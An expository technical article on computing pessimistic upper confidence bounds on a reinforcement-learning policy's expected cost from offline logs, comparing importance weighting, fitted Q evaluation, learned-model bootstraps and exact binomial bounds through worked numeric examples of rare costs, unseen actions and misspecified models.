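# Pessimistic upper bounds on policy cost from model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

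## What an upper bound on a policy's cost claims

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action, such as a patient's dose or a car's braking force, in every situation a system can meet. Off-policy evaluation uses records of how one policy behaved to estimate how a different policy would behave before anybody runs it. When the concern is harm, a best guess at the new policy's expected harm is of limited use because it may be too low. A cautious operator wants a number that the true expected harm very probably does not exceed, which is called an upper confidence bound on the policy's cost. There are many methods for computing such a bound, and they differ a good deal in how well they justify the claim that it very probably holds.

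The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At time step t the system is in a state s_t; the policy π chooses an action a_t, possibly at random; and a reward, a cost and a next state follow, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later steps count for less. The cost value of a policy is its expected discounted total cost,

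J_C(π) = E_π[ c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … ],

where c_t is the cost at step t. A safety constraint sets a cost limit b, and the task is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping J_C(π) ≤ b. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, for instance, work with fifteen simulated robot tasks whose limits are 20 or 25 per episode. A policy that simply copies all the logged behaviour runs up a cost of 106 on one of the tasks with a limit of 20, and of 10 on another. Papers also scale the cost value differently. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into an average cost per step; with γ = 0.99, an average of 0.1 corresponds to a discounted total of 10.

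In the offline version of the problem, the learner cannot interact with the environment. It must judge a target policy from a fixed log D of transitions (state, action, reward, cost, next state), produced by a behaviour policy that may act quite differently. The behaviour policy is sometimes unknown. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of medical records that list treatments and outcomes but not the rule the doctor used to choose treatments.

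Because J_C(π) is an expectation, a policy can keep it within a limit even if some episodes exceed that limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) considers a stricter, state-by-state notion of safety alongside the expected-cost constraint, and the difference can be large in practice. Haroon and Fleming's filtered policies kept their average cost within the limit on twelve of the fifteen tasks. But when they pooled the episodes from all fifteen tasks, including the three that failed, they used an exact binomial calculation to put the chance that an episode exceeds its limit at 0.224.

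### Why an estimate under the limit is not enough

Several families of estimators use the log to estimate J_C(π). The model-rollout method fits a model of the environment's dynamics, simulates the target policy in it and averages the simulated costs. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs no simulator. It learns the target policy's expected future cost from each state and action by repeated regression on the logged transitions. Both are direct methods, which use no importance weights. Importance weighting multiplies the cost of each logged trajectory by the ratio of the target policy's probability of the logged actions to the behaviour policy's. A doubly robust estimator corrects a direct method's prediction using that prediction's importance-weighted errors. Distribution correction reweights single transitions rather than whole trajectories, using the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency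 under the target policy to its frequency in the log.

Each of these yields a single estimate with some error. For rewards, the error may matter little because, as Lee and colleagues argue, a learner uses reward estimates mainly to rank its options, and adding 10 to every policy's estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. But a constraint compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so if every cost estimate is 10 too low, a policy with a true cost of 34 passes a limit of 25. Even with an unbiased estimator, if the errors are symmetric, a policy whose true cost is just above the limit will be estimated below it about half the time.

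Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. They drew between 10 and 2,000 trajectories from a behaviour policy and trained several algorithms on this log alone. One baseline fitted a CMDP to the log and solved it as if it were the true one. With few trajectories, its policies violated the limit badly. Keeping the new policy close to the behaviour policy helped when the behaviour policy's own cost value was 0.09. When it was 0.11, only the variant that constrained an upper bound on the cost generally met the limit. These violations reflect both estimation error and an optimiser's tendency to choose policies whose cost the estimate understates.

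Other papers report similar problems. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes off-policy evaluation as highly unstable and proposes a learner that avoids it. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, study a related setting in which the learner reuses old data but still collects new data. They attribute constraint violations partly to biased estimates of cumulative cost.

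### What the 95% refers to

An upper confidence bound is a number U(D), computed from the log, such that

P( J_C(π) ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05 the nominal level is 95%. It is easy to mistake which quantity here is random. The policy's cost value is a fixed number, though nobody knows it. The log is what varies: another month under the same behaviour policy would have brought different patients and different luck, hence another D and another U(D). The probability runs over those repeated datasets, for a policy that somebody fixed before looking at the data. (If the same log also served to choose the policy, the error rate can exceed δ.)

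The coverage rate is the share of repeated datasets in which the bound holds, and a method is valid if this rate reaches the nominal level. Researchers can easily check this in a simulator, but not in a real application, where they have only one log and don't know J_C(π). Hanna and colleagues, who worked with lower bounds on reward, established the true value of their target policy by running it a million times. They then generated 400 datasets of each size on one task and 100 on another, and counted how often the bound exceeded the true value. A high coverage rate is not enough to make a bound useful, since the largest cost that an episode could possibly incur is an upper bound with 100% coverage but tells us nothing about the policy.

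The most direct use of U(D) is as what *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a deployment gate, which runs the target policy only if U(D) ≤ b. A policy whose true cost exceeds b passes only when U(D) falls below that cost, which happens at most 5% of the time. Among the policies that pass, however, more than 5% may be over the limit. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies, each on its own fresh log. If 900 of them have true costs just above b, and the gate passes half of the 100 that are within the limit, the company will deploy 50 good policies and as many as 45 bad ones.

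Haroon and Fleming found an extreme case with a related certificate, which puts an upper limit on the share of unsafe trajectories in a training set. On a task called Ant, every certificate their procedure issued was false, but it issued one in under 1% of calibration draws, so it stayed well within its permitted error rate of 10%.

A cost limit also calls for a one-sided bound, because overstating the cost does not break the constraint. If the estimate's error is roughly normal, a two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way and leaves 2.5% in each tail. A one-sided 95% bound allows a 5% chance of falling below the true cost, so it is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. With an estimate of 20, a standard error of 3 and a limit of 25, the policy passes under the one-sided bound of 24.9 but fails if the upper end of the two-sided interval, 25.9, is used instead. That upper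 end is also a valid upper bound, but its nominal level is 97.5%. Anyone comparing two methods has to check which multiplier each of them used.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

The literature uses the word coverage in two senses. The first is the statistical sense defined above. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses "coverage probability" for the chance that an interval contains the return it predicts, and *PERRY* (2025), on confidence intervals for policy evaluation with auxiliary data, reports a "coverage rate" over 50 repetitions at δ = 0.05. In the second sense, used by Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, coverage is the degree to which the data distribution contains relevant information about the target policy. Data support is a less confusing name for this second sense.

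The simplest measure of data support compares the share of (discounted) time the target policy spends on a state-action pair with that pair's share of the data, and takes the largest ratio over all pairs. If the target policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the log, the ratio is at least 100, and a log of 10,000 transitions contains only ten from that situation. If the situation never occurs in the log's distribution, the ratio is infinite. Amortila and colleagues call this the most naive definition, and refined versions use the structure of the problem to require less data support. In the standard guarantees, the evaluation error grows with such a quantity and shrinks with the number of samples. Evaluating a given policy is easier in this respect than searching for the best one, because the data need to support only that policy's own path, as *PAC Guarantees for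 Reinforcement Learning* points out.

A shortage of relevant data does not necessarily lower the coverage rate, because a valid method gives a looser bound where data are scarce, perhaps so loose that no policy passes. The danger comes from methods that extrapolate across the gap in the data and still give a tight bound.

### Guaranteed, asymptotic and heuristic bounds

Some bounds hold with their stated confidence at every sample size. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) obtains one by applying a concentration inequality to importance-weighted returns. Such an inequality limits how far an average of independent random variables is likely to be from its expected value. Other bounds become correct only as the amount of data grows. For example, a one-sided t-test on the same weighted returns assumes that their average is normally distributed,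 which is a good approximation in large samples but can be a poor one in small samples. A third kind of bound is heuristic and has no stated confidence level. COptiDICE constrains an "upper bound" that it computes by reweighting the logged data towards costly transitions, up to a distance ε from the original data. The user tunes ε by hand, so nobody can say how often the bound holds.

In a companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the same three authors (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) draw a similar distinction. They call an algorithm semi-safe if it would be safe except that it relies on one false but reasonable assumption, such as normality. To measure the effect of such an assumption, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution, whose long upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, and computed a 95% lower bound on the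 mean, repeating this 100,000 times. The concentration inequality never failed, although a 5% failure rate was allowed. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. A bootstrap with a correction for skew stayed near 5% throughout.

Zero failures in 100,000 trials suggest that a bound is loose, and a bound can be too loose to be informative. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* compared bounds on mountain car, a standard toy problem, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return over 100,000 trajectories was 0.191. The paper's own inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154, while the classical Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gave an equally valid bound of −5,831,000. The second bound is so low because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, about 10^9.4, even though the largest in the data was around 316.

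A guaranteed bound can be conservative even without importance weights. Haroon and Fleming ran their finished policies and applied a finite-sample bound to the observed costs. The bound certified ten of the fifteen tasks on every seed, although the average cost was within the limit on twelve. Heuristic bounds carry a different risk, because success on one set of tasks is weak evidence of success on another. COptiDICE did well in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, but when Haroon and Fleming trained it on their fifteen tasks, it kept the cost within the limit on only two, though its bound may not be the only cause.

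### From a lower bound on reward to an upper bound on cost

Most papers in this area prove lower bounds on expected reward. Converting one takes a change of sign. Define the reward as minus the cost, and a lower bound L on the expected return becomes an upper bound of −L on J_C(π), with the same level. Many methods require returns between 0 and 1. Then let C_max be the largest total cost that a trajectory can incur, work with the return R = 1 − C/C_max, and convert the lower bound on its expectation into

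U = C_max(1 − L).

For an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, each costing at most 1, a cost limit of 25 requires L ≥ 0.975. A lower bound of 0.154 would give an upper bound of 846 on the cost.

The weighted costs can also be bounded from above directly, without the conversion, and *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) computes both a lower and an upper bound on performance from the same estimator. But the direct approach fails if the target policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never takes. Thomas and colleagues prove that importance weighting then underestimates a non-negative return on average, because trajectories that the behaviour policy could not produce drop out of the sum. This underestimate is harmless for a lower bound on reward, but it can make an upper bound on raw cost too low.

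Suppose that in a one-step problem the behaviour policy always chooses a harmless action with cost 0. The target policy chooses that action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses one that is absent from the log and has cost 1, so its expected cost is 0.1. Every weighted cost in the log is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and a t-test on those zeros gives an upper bound of 0, which is too low. If we use the return R = 1 − C instead, every weighted return is 0.9. The lower bound L on the return is then at most 0.9, and the upper bound U = 1 − L on the cost is at least 0.1, which is correct. The rescaling in effect assigns the maximum cost to the missing trajectories. Capping very large weighted returns, the technique behind Thomas and colleagues' inequality, is likewise safe for rescaled returns and unsafe for raw costs.

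The conversion does not remove the asymmetry of the tails. In the gamma experiment, the long tail ran upwards and the bound was a lower bound, so a sample that missed the tail pushed the bound down, which was the safe direction. When costs are rare and large, missing the tail also pushes an upper bound on cost down, which is unsafe. To leave out importance weights, suppose the log comes from the target policy itself, and one episode in a hundred costs 100 while the rest cost nothing. The cost value is 1. A log of 100 episodes contains no costly episode with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In every such log, the average cost and the spread are both 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0. The bootstrap does too, since resampling zeros produces only zeros. The coverage rate of these nominal 95% bounds is therefore at most 63%. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which takes the maximum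 of 100 as an input, gives 12.2 on the same log. That bound holds, but it is too loose to help an operator whose limit is 5.

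## The errors that a bound has to cover

The target policy itself produced the log of harmless episodes at the end of the last section, so chance was the only source of error. Usually a different policy, called the behaviour policy, produces the log, and a bound on the cost value then has to cover three kinds of error. First, logs vary by chance from one to the next. Second, the behaviour policy may never take some of the actions that the target policy takes, so the log contains no information about their costs. Third, the model or regression that an analyst fits to the log may belong to a class that excludes the truth, as when straight lines are fitted to a curve.

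Of these errors, only chance variation reliably shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. It is also the only one that reliably makes models refitted to resampled data disagree, though even it can fail to do so when costs are rare.

### A rare cost and ten observations

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions. Action A always has cost 0. Action B has cost 1 with probability 0.05 and cost 0 otherwise. The target policy always takes B, so its cost value is 0.05, five times the cost limit of 0.01. The behaviour policy takes B with probability 0.1, and the log holds 100 episodes, ten of which used B. The probability that all ten of those episodes had cost 0 is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

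On such a log all the usual estimators return 0. A tabular model, which keeps a separate record for each action, estimates B's expected cost by its logged average. FQE has no later steps to look ahead to, so it computes the same average. Importance weighting multiplies the cost of each use of B by 1/0.1 = 10 and the cost of each use of A by 0, then averages a hundred zeros. For the doubly robust estimator, Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-step formula which in this example becomes the average over the log of

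Ĉ(B) + ρ(c − Ĉ(a)),

where a and c are the logged action and cost, ρ is the importance weight and Ĉ is the fitted cost. Every term is 0. The correction can only repair a fitted cost that disagrees with some logged cost, and here none does.

As with the earlier log of harmless episodes, the spread is also 0, because a hundred refitted models all give the same estimate. An upper bound built on that spread is therefore 0, and the policy passes a deployment gate. In the other 40% of logs, at least one cost appears and the estimate is 0.1 or more, which is above the true value. So a nominal 95% bound of this kind has a coverage rate of at most about 40%, whichever of the four estimators it starts from.

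The trouble lies in treating the observed frequency as the probability. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports the same complaint from reliability engineering, where maximum likelihood assigns probability zero to any failure that nobody has yet observed. An exact binomial bound avoids this by asking how large B's cost probability p could be without making the log surprising. Ten harmless uses in a row have probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when

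p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is valid at every sample size. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify policies whose inner workings the evaluator can't see, because normal approximations cover the true failure probability too rarely when it is near 0 or 1. The bound requires independent episodes that either fail or don't, which *CORE-RL* gets by running the policy in a simulator. The example meets this requirement only because each use of B is a complete run of the target policy. If an episode had three steps and the behaviour policy matched the target policy's action a tenth of the time at each step, one logged episode in a thousand would be a complete run of the target policy.

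The bound of 0.259 holds but is 26 times the limit. Certifying a limit of 0.01 when no cost has occurred requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which means 299 uses of B, or roughly 3,000 logged episodes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb that medical researchers use for the same purpose. If none of n patients suffers a given harm and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01 requires about 300 patients. The 299 uses are a minimum, because a single cost among them raises the requirement to 473. Even a policy with a true cost of 0.005, half the limit, has no cost in 299 uses only 22% of the time.

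Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove that any valid bound of the form "average plus a margin that depends on the variance" needs a positive margin even when the observed variance is zero. They compare two cost distributions between 0 and 1. In the harmless one, the cost always takes the same value, slightly below the threshold. In the dangerous one, it usually takes that value but is occasionally 1, which lifts the mean above the threshold by the same amount. Over n draws, the dangerous distribution often produces the same constant sample as the harmless one, so a rule that readily accepts the harmless one must also accept the dangerous one too often. For a limit of 0.01, ten observations and a 5% error rate, their formula gives a margin of at least 0.01, which is as large as the limit itself. The paper concerns learners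 that gather data as they go, but the argument applies to any independent, bounded costs.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Rare costs are still a problem of sample size, which a log with thousands of uses of B would solve. But if the behaviour policy never takes B, another million episodes would add no information about B, since they would all record A. By contrast, an action that the behaviour policy takes 1% of the time may well be missing by chance from a log of 100 episodes, but a much longer log will almost certainly contain it.

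Importance weighting assigns zero cost to these missing actions. For one-step problems, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that the estimate falls short, on average, by exactly the expected reward (here, the expected cost) of the missing actions. If the target policy always takes B, the estimate is 0 at any sample size, with no spread between resamples, and the shortfall is the policy's entire expected cost. A direct method can do better or worse, depending on the assumptions it uses for B.

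A wrong model class can cause as large an error even when the log contains every action. Suppose that B is harmful only on icy roads, where it has a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 1, and that roads are icy in 10% of episodes. The target policy's cost value is still 0.05. The behaviour policy takes B in 1% of icy episodes and 11% of dry ones, which again comes to 10% overall. An analyst fits a model that predicts cost from the action alone. Only one in a hundred logged uses of B happened on ice, so the model estimates B's cost at about 0.005. With ten million episodes, the standard error is 0.00007 and the nominal 95% upper bound is 0.0051, about half the limit and a tenth of the true cost. More data brings the bound closer to the model's estimate but does not correct that estimate. In this example, importance weights that take the road into account would remove the bias, because they count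 each use of B on ice 100 times and each use on a dry road about nine times.

Resampling doesn't reveal an error caused by something the model class leaves out, because every refitted model leaves it out too. In one of their two tasks, Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted one set of models with squares and cubes of each state variable but no linear term, although the true dynamics were linear. As the log grew, the resulting lower bound on reward settled at the wrong value. It was too low, which is safe, but they warn that an incorrect model can also put the bound too high. Fitting the value function directly, as FQE does, can have the same problem. Jiang and Li consider the error from a restricted function class generally impossible to estimate from data, so they distrust confidence claims based on regression alone.

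A class of flexible models, such as neural networks, is less likely to exclude the truth, but it introduces a related bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of networks on an artificial curve that wiggled rapidly in a region with almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated fits, kept the networks from following the wiggles, although networks of this type can represent them. All of them missed the curve in much the same way. Their disagreement, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data), therefore stayed low, and the ensemble counted its error as aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the environment). More data might well remove this bias, as it would chance variation, but refitting the models on the same log repeats it, as it would the error from a wrong model class. One artificial curve can't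 show how often this happens, but the paper's general argument doesn't depend on the example. That argument is that measuring the bias requires the true distribution, which the ensemble doesn't have.

### A limit on the bias of a learned model

If the bias can't be measured, perhaps an analyst can at least cap it and add the cap to the upper bound. Hanna and colleagues derived such a cap for estimates that come from simulating the target policy in a learned model. For an episode of L steps, each costing between 0 and c_max, it reads

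|Ĵ_C(π) − J_C(π)| ≤ 2√2 · L · c_max · √( E[ ρ(H) · log( p(H) / p̂(H) ) ] ).

Here Ĵ_C(π) is the model's estimate and H is a whole trajectory drawn from the behaviour policy. The target policy would produce that trajectory with probability p(H) in the real environment and p̂(H) in the model.

The logarithm measures how badly the model understates the probability of what really happens. Its average over the target policy's trajectories is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the model reproduces the real distribution exactly. The trajectories come from the behaviour policy, so the importance weight ρ(H) converts an average over them into an average over the target policy's trajectories. Model errors therefore count in proportion to how often the target policy encounters them. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the divergence to limit how much probability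 the model can have misplaced. Multiplying by L · c_max, the largest possible total cost, covers the worst case, in which the misplaced probability belongs to the highest-cost trajectories. The cap holds whether or not the model class contains the real distribution.

The cap is also very loose. Take an episode of 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, with normally distributed noise in the dynamics. If the model's predicted next state is off by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation at every step, the divergence adds up to 0.125 and the cap equals 100, the most an episode can cost. To bring the cap down to 5, the error at each step would have to be one four-hundredth of a standard deviation. A sharper version of the proof would divide the cap by four, but it would still be too loose. In the example of the rare cost, the tabular model gives the costly outcome probability 0 when the true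 probability is 0.05, which makes the logarithm, and therefore the cap, infinite.

Nobody can compute the divergence, because it depends on the true dynamics. Hanna and colleagues replace it with the model's importance-weighted prediction loss on the log. In discrete problems this loss is never smaller than the divergence, but it also includes the randomness of the environment. A model that assigns the correct probabilities to a fair coin flip still has a loss of 0.69, which makes the cap on the bias 2.35 times the largest possible cost, although the actual bias is zero. In continuous problems the loss can fall below the divergence, and the cap is then only approximate. A version that holds for a finite log also needs an upper limit on the importance weights, which an analyst can't supply if the behaviour policy is unknown.

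Hanna and colleagues left the cap out of their intervals because it scales with the largest possible return. Correcting for it would lose the data efficiency that made a model attractive, even where the actual bias is small. They use the cap as a diagnostic instead, because a model with a low importance-weighted prediction loss is likely to have a low bias. That helps in choosing between methods, but the stated 95% confidence level still does not account for bias.

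### What a method assumes about actions it has not seen

When the log lacks an action, the model needs an assumption about what that action does, and whether the resulting error is safe depends on the assumption. Hanna and colleagues used a tabular model for mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, which takes the target policy about 35 steps, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Their model kept the car in place for any state and action absent from the log. A simulated car that tried an unseen action therefore lost time and collected another −1, so the model underestimated the policy's reward. This error is pessimistic for a lower bound on reward, so it made their bound looser but not unsafe. If each step is counted as a cost of 1, the same error makes an upper bound on cost too high,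 which is also safe.

The same default becomes optimistic when the cost arises only on moving. For example, a delivery robot needs 35 moves to cross a warehouse, and each move has a 1% chance of a collision, which costs 1. Its true cost value is 0.35. If the model has no data for the eleventh move and leaves the robot standing there for the rest of the episode, it predicts 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the robot appears to meet a limit of 0.2 that it actually exceeds.

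Other methods have defaults that nobody chose deliberately. A linear regression with one coefficient per action gives an unseen action a cost of exactly 0, because regularisation pulls its coefficient towards zero. Importance weighting also gives unseen actions a cost of 0. It has a milder form of the problem even when every action is in the log, because most importance weights are close to zero and pull the estimate towards zero in a typical sample. Hanna and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that bootstrap bounds on such estimates were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The same rescaling protects against missing actions.

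The cautious choice is to assume that an unseen action incurs the maximum cost from then until the end of the episode. This can only overstate the action's cost, but the overstatement can be large. If the target policy begins 3% of its episodes with an unseen action and an episode can cost up to 1,000, the default alone adds 30 to the estimate, enough to exceed a limit of 25. The default also protects only against actions that are entirely absent from the log. If the log contains no uses of B, a tabular model with this default estimates B's cost as 1. If the log contains a single use, there is a 95% chance that the use was harmless, in which case the model estimates the cost as 0.

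## Bootstrapping learned models

A model fitted to one log yields a single estimate of the cost value, which doesn't show how much the estimate would change if chance had produced a different log. The bootstrap estimates this variation by treating the log as if it contained every episode that could occur and drawing new logs from it. Hanna and colleagues apply the bootstrap to learned models of the environment's dynamics. They compute lower bounds on reward, but the same procedure gives an upper bound on cost in five steps.

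1. Draw n trajectories at random from the n in the log, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the dynamics model, including the distribution of starting states, to this resampled log.
3. Simulate the target policy many times in the fitted model and average the total costs.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are B estimates of J_C(π).
5. Sort the estimates and take the value that only a share δ of them exceed.

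With B = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is roughly the 100th largest estimate. The procedure resamples whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. A given trajectory has about a 37% chance of being missing from a resampled log, so the fitted models differ most in situations that few trajectories reached. If only one trajectory contains a particular action, more than a third of the models have no data on that action and use the analyst's default for unseen actions.

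### Three ways to read off the bound

Step 5 gives what statisticians call a percentile bound. Other versions use the same B estimates but read the bound off differently. Write Ĵ for the estimate from the original log and q(p) for the value that a share p of the bootstrap estimates do not exceed. At a nominal level of 95%, the percentile bound is q(0.95). The basic bound, also called reflected or pivot, is

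2Ĵ − q(0.05).

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bound is q(p*), where

p* = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.645) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.645)) ).

To compute the basic bound, the analyst finds the distance d such that the estimate falls at least d below Ĵ in 5% of resampled logs, then adds d to Ĵ. This assumes that Ĵ likewise falls at least d below the true cost in 5% of real logs. Adding d also corrects for a bias that resampling reproduces. For example, if the model gives unseen actions a default cost of 0, Ĵ tends to fall below the true cost. Estimates from resampled logs tend to fall below Ĵ for the same reason, since those logs lack even more actions than the original. This downward shift in the resampled estimates raises the basic bound but lowers the percentile bound.

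BCa also takes a percentile of the bootstrap estimates, but it adjusts the level p* for bias and skew. The bias term z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of bootstrap estimates below Ĵ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The analyst computes the skew term a by re-estimating the cost with each trajectory left out in turn. If both terms are zero, p* is 0.95 and BCa gives the same bound as the percentile method.

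A small example shows how far the versions can differ. Suppose the target policy itself produced 100 one-step episodes, five of which had a cost of 1. The fitted model then gives each episode a 5% chance of a cost of 1, so Ĵ = 0.05. The number of episodes with a cost of 1 in a resampled log is binomial with mean 5, and its 5% and 95% quantiles are 2 and 9.

- The percentile bound is 0.09.
- The basic bound is 2 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08.
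- For BCa, z₀ is 0.065 (counting half of the ties) and a is 0.069, so p* is 0.977 and the bound is 0.10.

The exact Clopper–Pearson bound on the same log is 0.102. With a cost limit of 0.085, the policy would pass under the basic bound and fail under the other three. The basic bound is too low because rare costs skew the bootstrap estimates. They reach 0.04 above Ĵ but only 0.03 below it, and the basic method reflects them around Ĵ, which places its upper bound only 0.03 above Ĵ. A true cost of 0.10 would still produce five or fewer costs in about 6% of logs, so a 95% upper bound should be slightly above 0.10.

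BCa, which corrects for skew, stayed near the allowed 5% error rate in the gamma experiment of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. The percentile bound is simpler and more common, but Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that percentile intervals have poor coverage in small samples. Part of the reason is that they are too narrow. For ten roughly normal values, the percentile bound adds about 1.56 standard errors to the average, whereas a t-test bound, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error itself, adds 1.83. If the log contains no costs, no version of the bootstrap gives a useful bound, and BCa's formula for *a* becomes 0/0.

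### What Hanna, Stone and Niekum measured

Hanna and colleagues tested the percentile version with B = 2,000 and a nominal level of 95%. On Mountain Car, where the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, the model-based bound exceeded the true reward in far fewer than 5% of the 400 repetitions once the log held more than a handful of trajectories. The bound was still about as tight as those of the competing methods or tighter, except on small logs, where one bootstrap of importance-weighted rewards did better. They attribute this to the low variance of model-based estimates, with which even a bound that almost never fails can lie close to the true value.

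The other task, CliffWorld, is closer to a safety problem. A point mass with a continuous position and velocity has to steer around cliffs to reach a goal, and falling off one brings a large penalty. The behaviour policy was a noisier version of the target policy. Error rates were near the allowed 5%, but each was estimated from only 100 repetitions. Five failures in 100 are compatible with a true error rate between 1.6% and 11.3%, so the experiment could not distinguish a valid bound from one that fails twice as often as it should.

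With only two trajectories in the log, error rates could exceed 5% for every bootstrap method. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target policy produced both trajectories, the estimate is their average cost, and costs are symmetric around the true value J_C(π). A quarter of the resampled logs contain the costlier trajectory twice, so the percentile bound equals that trajectory's cost. The bound is too low whenever both trajectories cost less than J_C(π), which happens 25% of the time. With n trajectories, the bound still cannot exceed the largest observed cost, and all n cost less than J_C(π) with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is below 5% only when n is at least five. When costs are rare, many more trajectories are needed, because most episodes then cost less than the average.

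CliffWorld is also the task on which Hanna and colleagues fitted the misspecified polynomial model described earlier, whose bound settled too low. A bound that settles below the true reward eventually stops failing, so its error rate looks excellent. If the same model had overestimated the reward instead, its error rate would have approached 100% as the log grew, because the spread of the bootstrap estimates shrinks while the bias remains. An error rate measured on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a wrong model will behave on another.

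Hanna and colleagues call their bounds semi-safe, Thomas and colleagues' term for bounds that rely on a false but reasonable assumption. Here the assumption is that estimates vary between resampled logs as they would between real ones. This becomes true as the log grows but may be false for any particular log, so the bootstrap targets an error rate of 5%, but the actual rate can be higher or lower. Hanna and colleagues accept this because the bootstrap needs far less data, and they point out that medical researchers rely on bootstrap intervals for high-risk predictions.

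The label is too generous for a learned model, however, because using one also assumes that the model class can represent the true dynamics, and more data does not make that assumption any truer. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend the model-based bootstrap mainly where the model predicts held-out data well, preferably after weighting its errors towards the target policy's behaviour. They also recommend it when the target policy is deterministic, since importance weights are then zero wherever the behaviour policy chose a different action. It may be the only option when the behaviour policy is unknown.

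### When the bootstrap is valid

Hanna and colleagues did not prove that their bounds become correct with enough data. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, looked for conditions under which the bounds do. Their analysis covers both learned models and Q-evaluation, which give the same answer when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. They use the basic version of the bootstrap, although their pseudocode labels it "bias-corrected".

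Kostrikov and Nachum's Theorem 1 assumes that the logged transitions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that rewards (here, costs) are bounded, and that every state-action pair the target policy visits has probability above some fixed ε > 0 in the data distribution. The coverage rate of a 95% interval or one-sided bound then approaches 95%, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. The theorem gives no constant, so an operator with 200 transitions cannot use it to determine whether the coverage rate is 94% or 60%. Kostrikov and Nachum expect coverage to be too low in finite samples, because the estimate usually varies less between resampled logs than between real ones.

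The proof treats the cost estimate as a function of each transition's share of the data. The shares in a real log differ slightly from the true shares, and the shares in a resampled log differ slightly from those in the real log. The bootstrap works if the estimate responds to both differences in the same way, which follows from a smoothness property called Hadamard differentiability. This property means that a small change in the shares moves the estimate in proportion, and that nearly identical changes have nearly identical effects.

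*Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, describes a case where smoothness fails. An experimenter compares two treatments and reports the larger mean. When the two means are exactly equal, raising one of them raises the result but lowering it changes nothing, and the standard bootstrap is invalid at this kink. More generally, *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) shows that when the underlying estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the bootstrap is always invalid wherever the function is not fully Hadamard differentiable.

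For a learned model, how steeply the estimated cost responds to changes in the data depends on the distribution-correction ratio, which is a state-action pair's frequency under the target policy divided by its frequency in the data. With a ratio of 100 and a log of 10,000 transitions, as in the earlier example of poor data support, one extra transition whose cost is 1 above the pair's average moves the estimated cost per step by about 100/10,000 = 0.01. If every pair has probability at least ε in the data, the ratio cannot exceed 1/ε. This minimum also limits the steepness for data distributions close to the true one, which matters because resampled logs never match the true distribution exactly.

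Earlier work on off-policy evaluation often assumed only the weaker condition that the ratio stays below some finite number. Theorem 2 shows that this is not enough. With costs in place of rewards, the counterexample starts in a state from which the environment moves to one of infinitely many others, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, where the probability of reaching s_N falls like 1/N². Those states have zero cost, but the model assigns a default cost of 1 to any state absent from the data. The data come from the target policy itself, so the ratio is exactly 1 everywhere. But the probability of s_N approaches zero as N grows, so the probabilities have no positive minimum ε.

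For large enough N, a tiny change in the data distribution removes s_N altogether. The estimated cost of s_N then jumps from 0 to 1, and the policy's estimated cost jumps with it. Restoring any amount of s_N, even a billionth of the data, reverses the whole jump. Because an arbitrarily small change in the data can move the policy's estimated cost by a fixed amount, the response cannot be proportional to the change.

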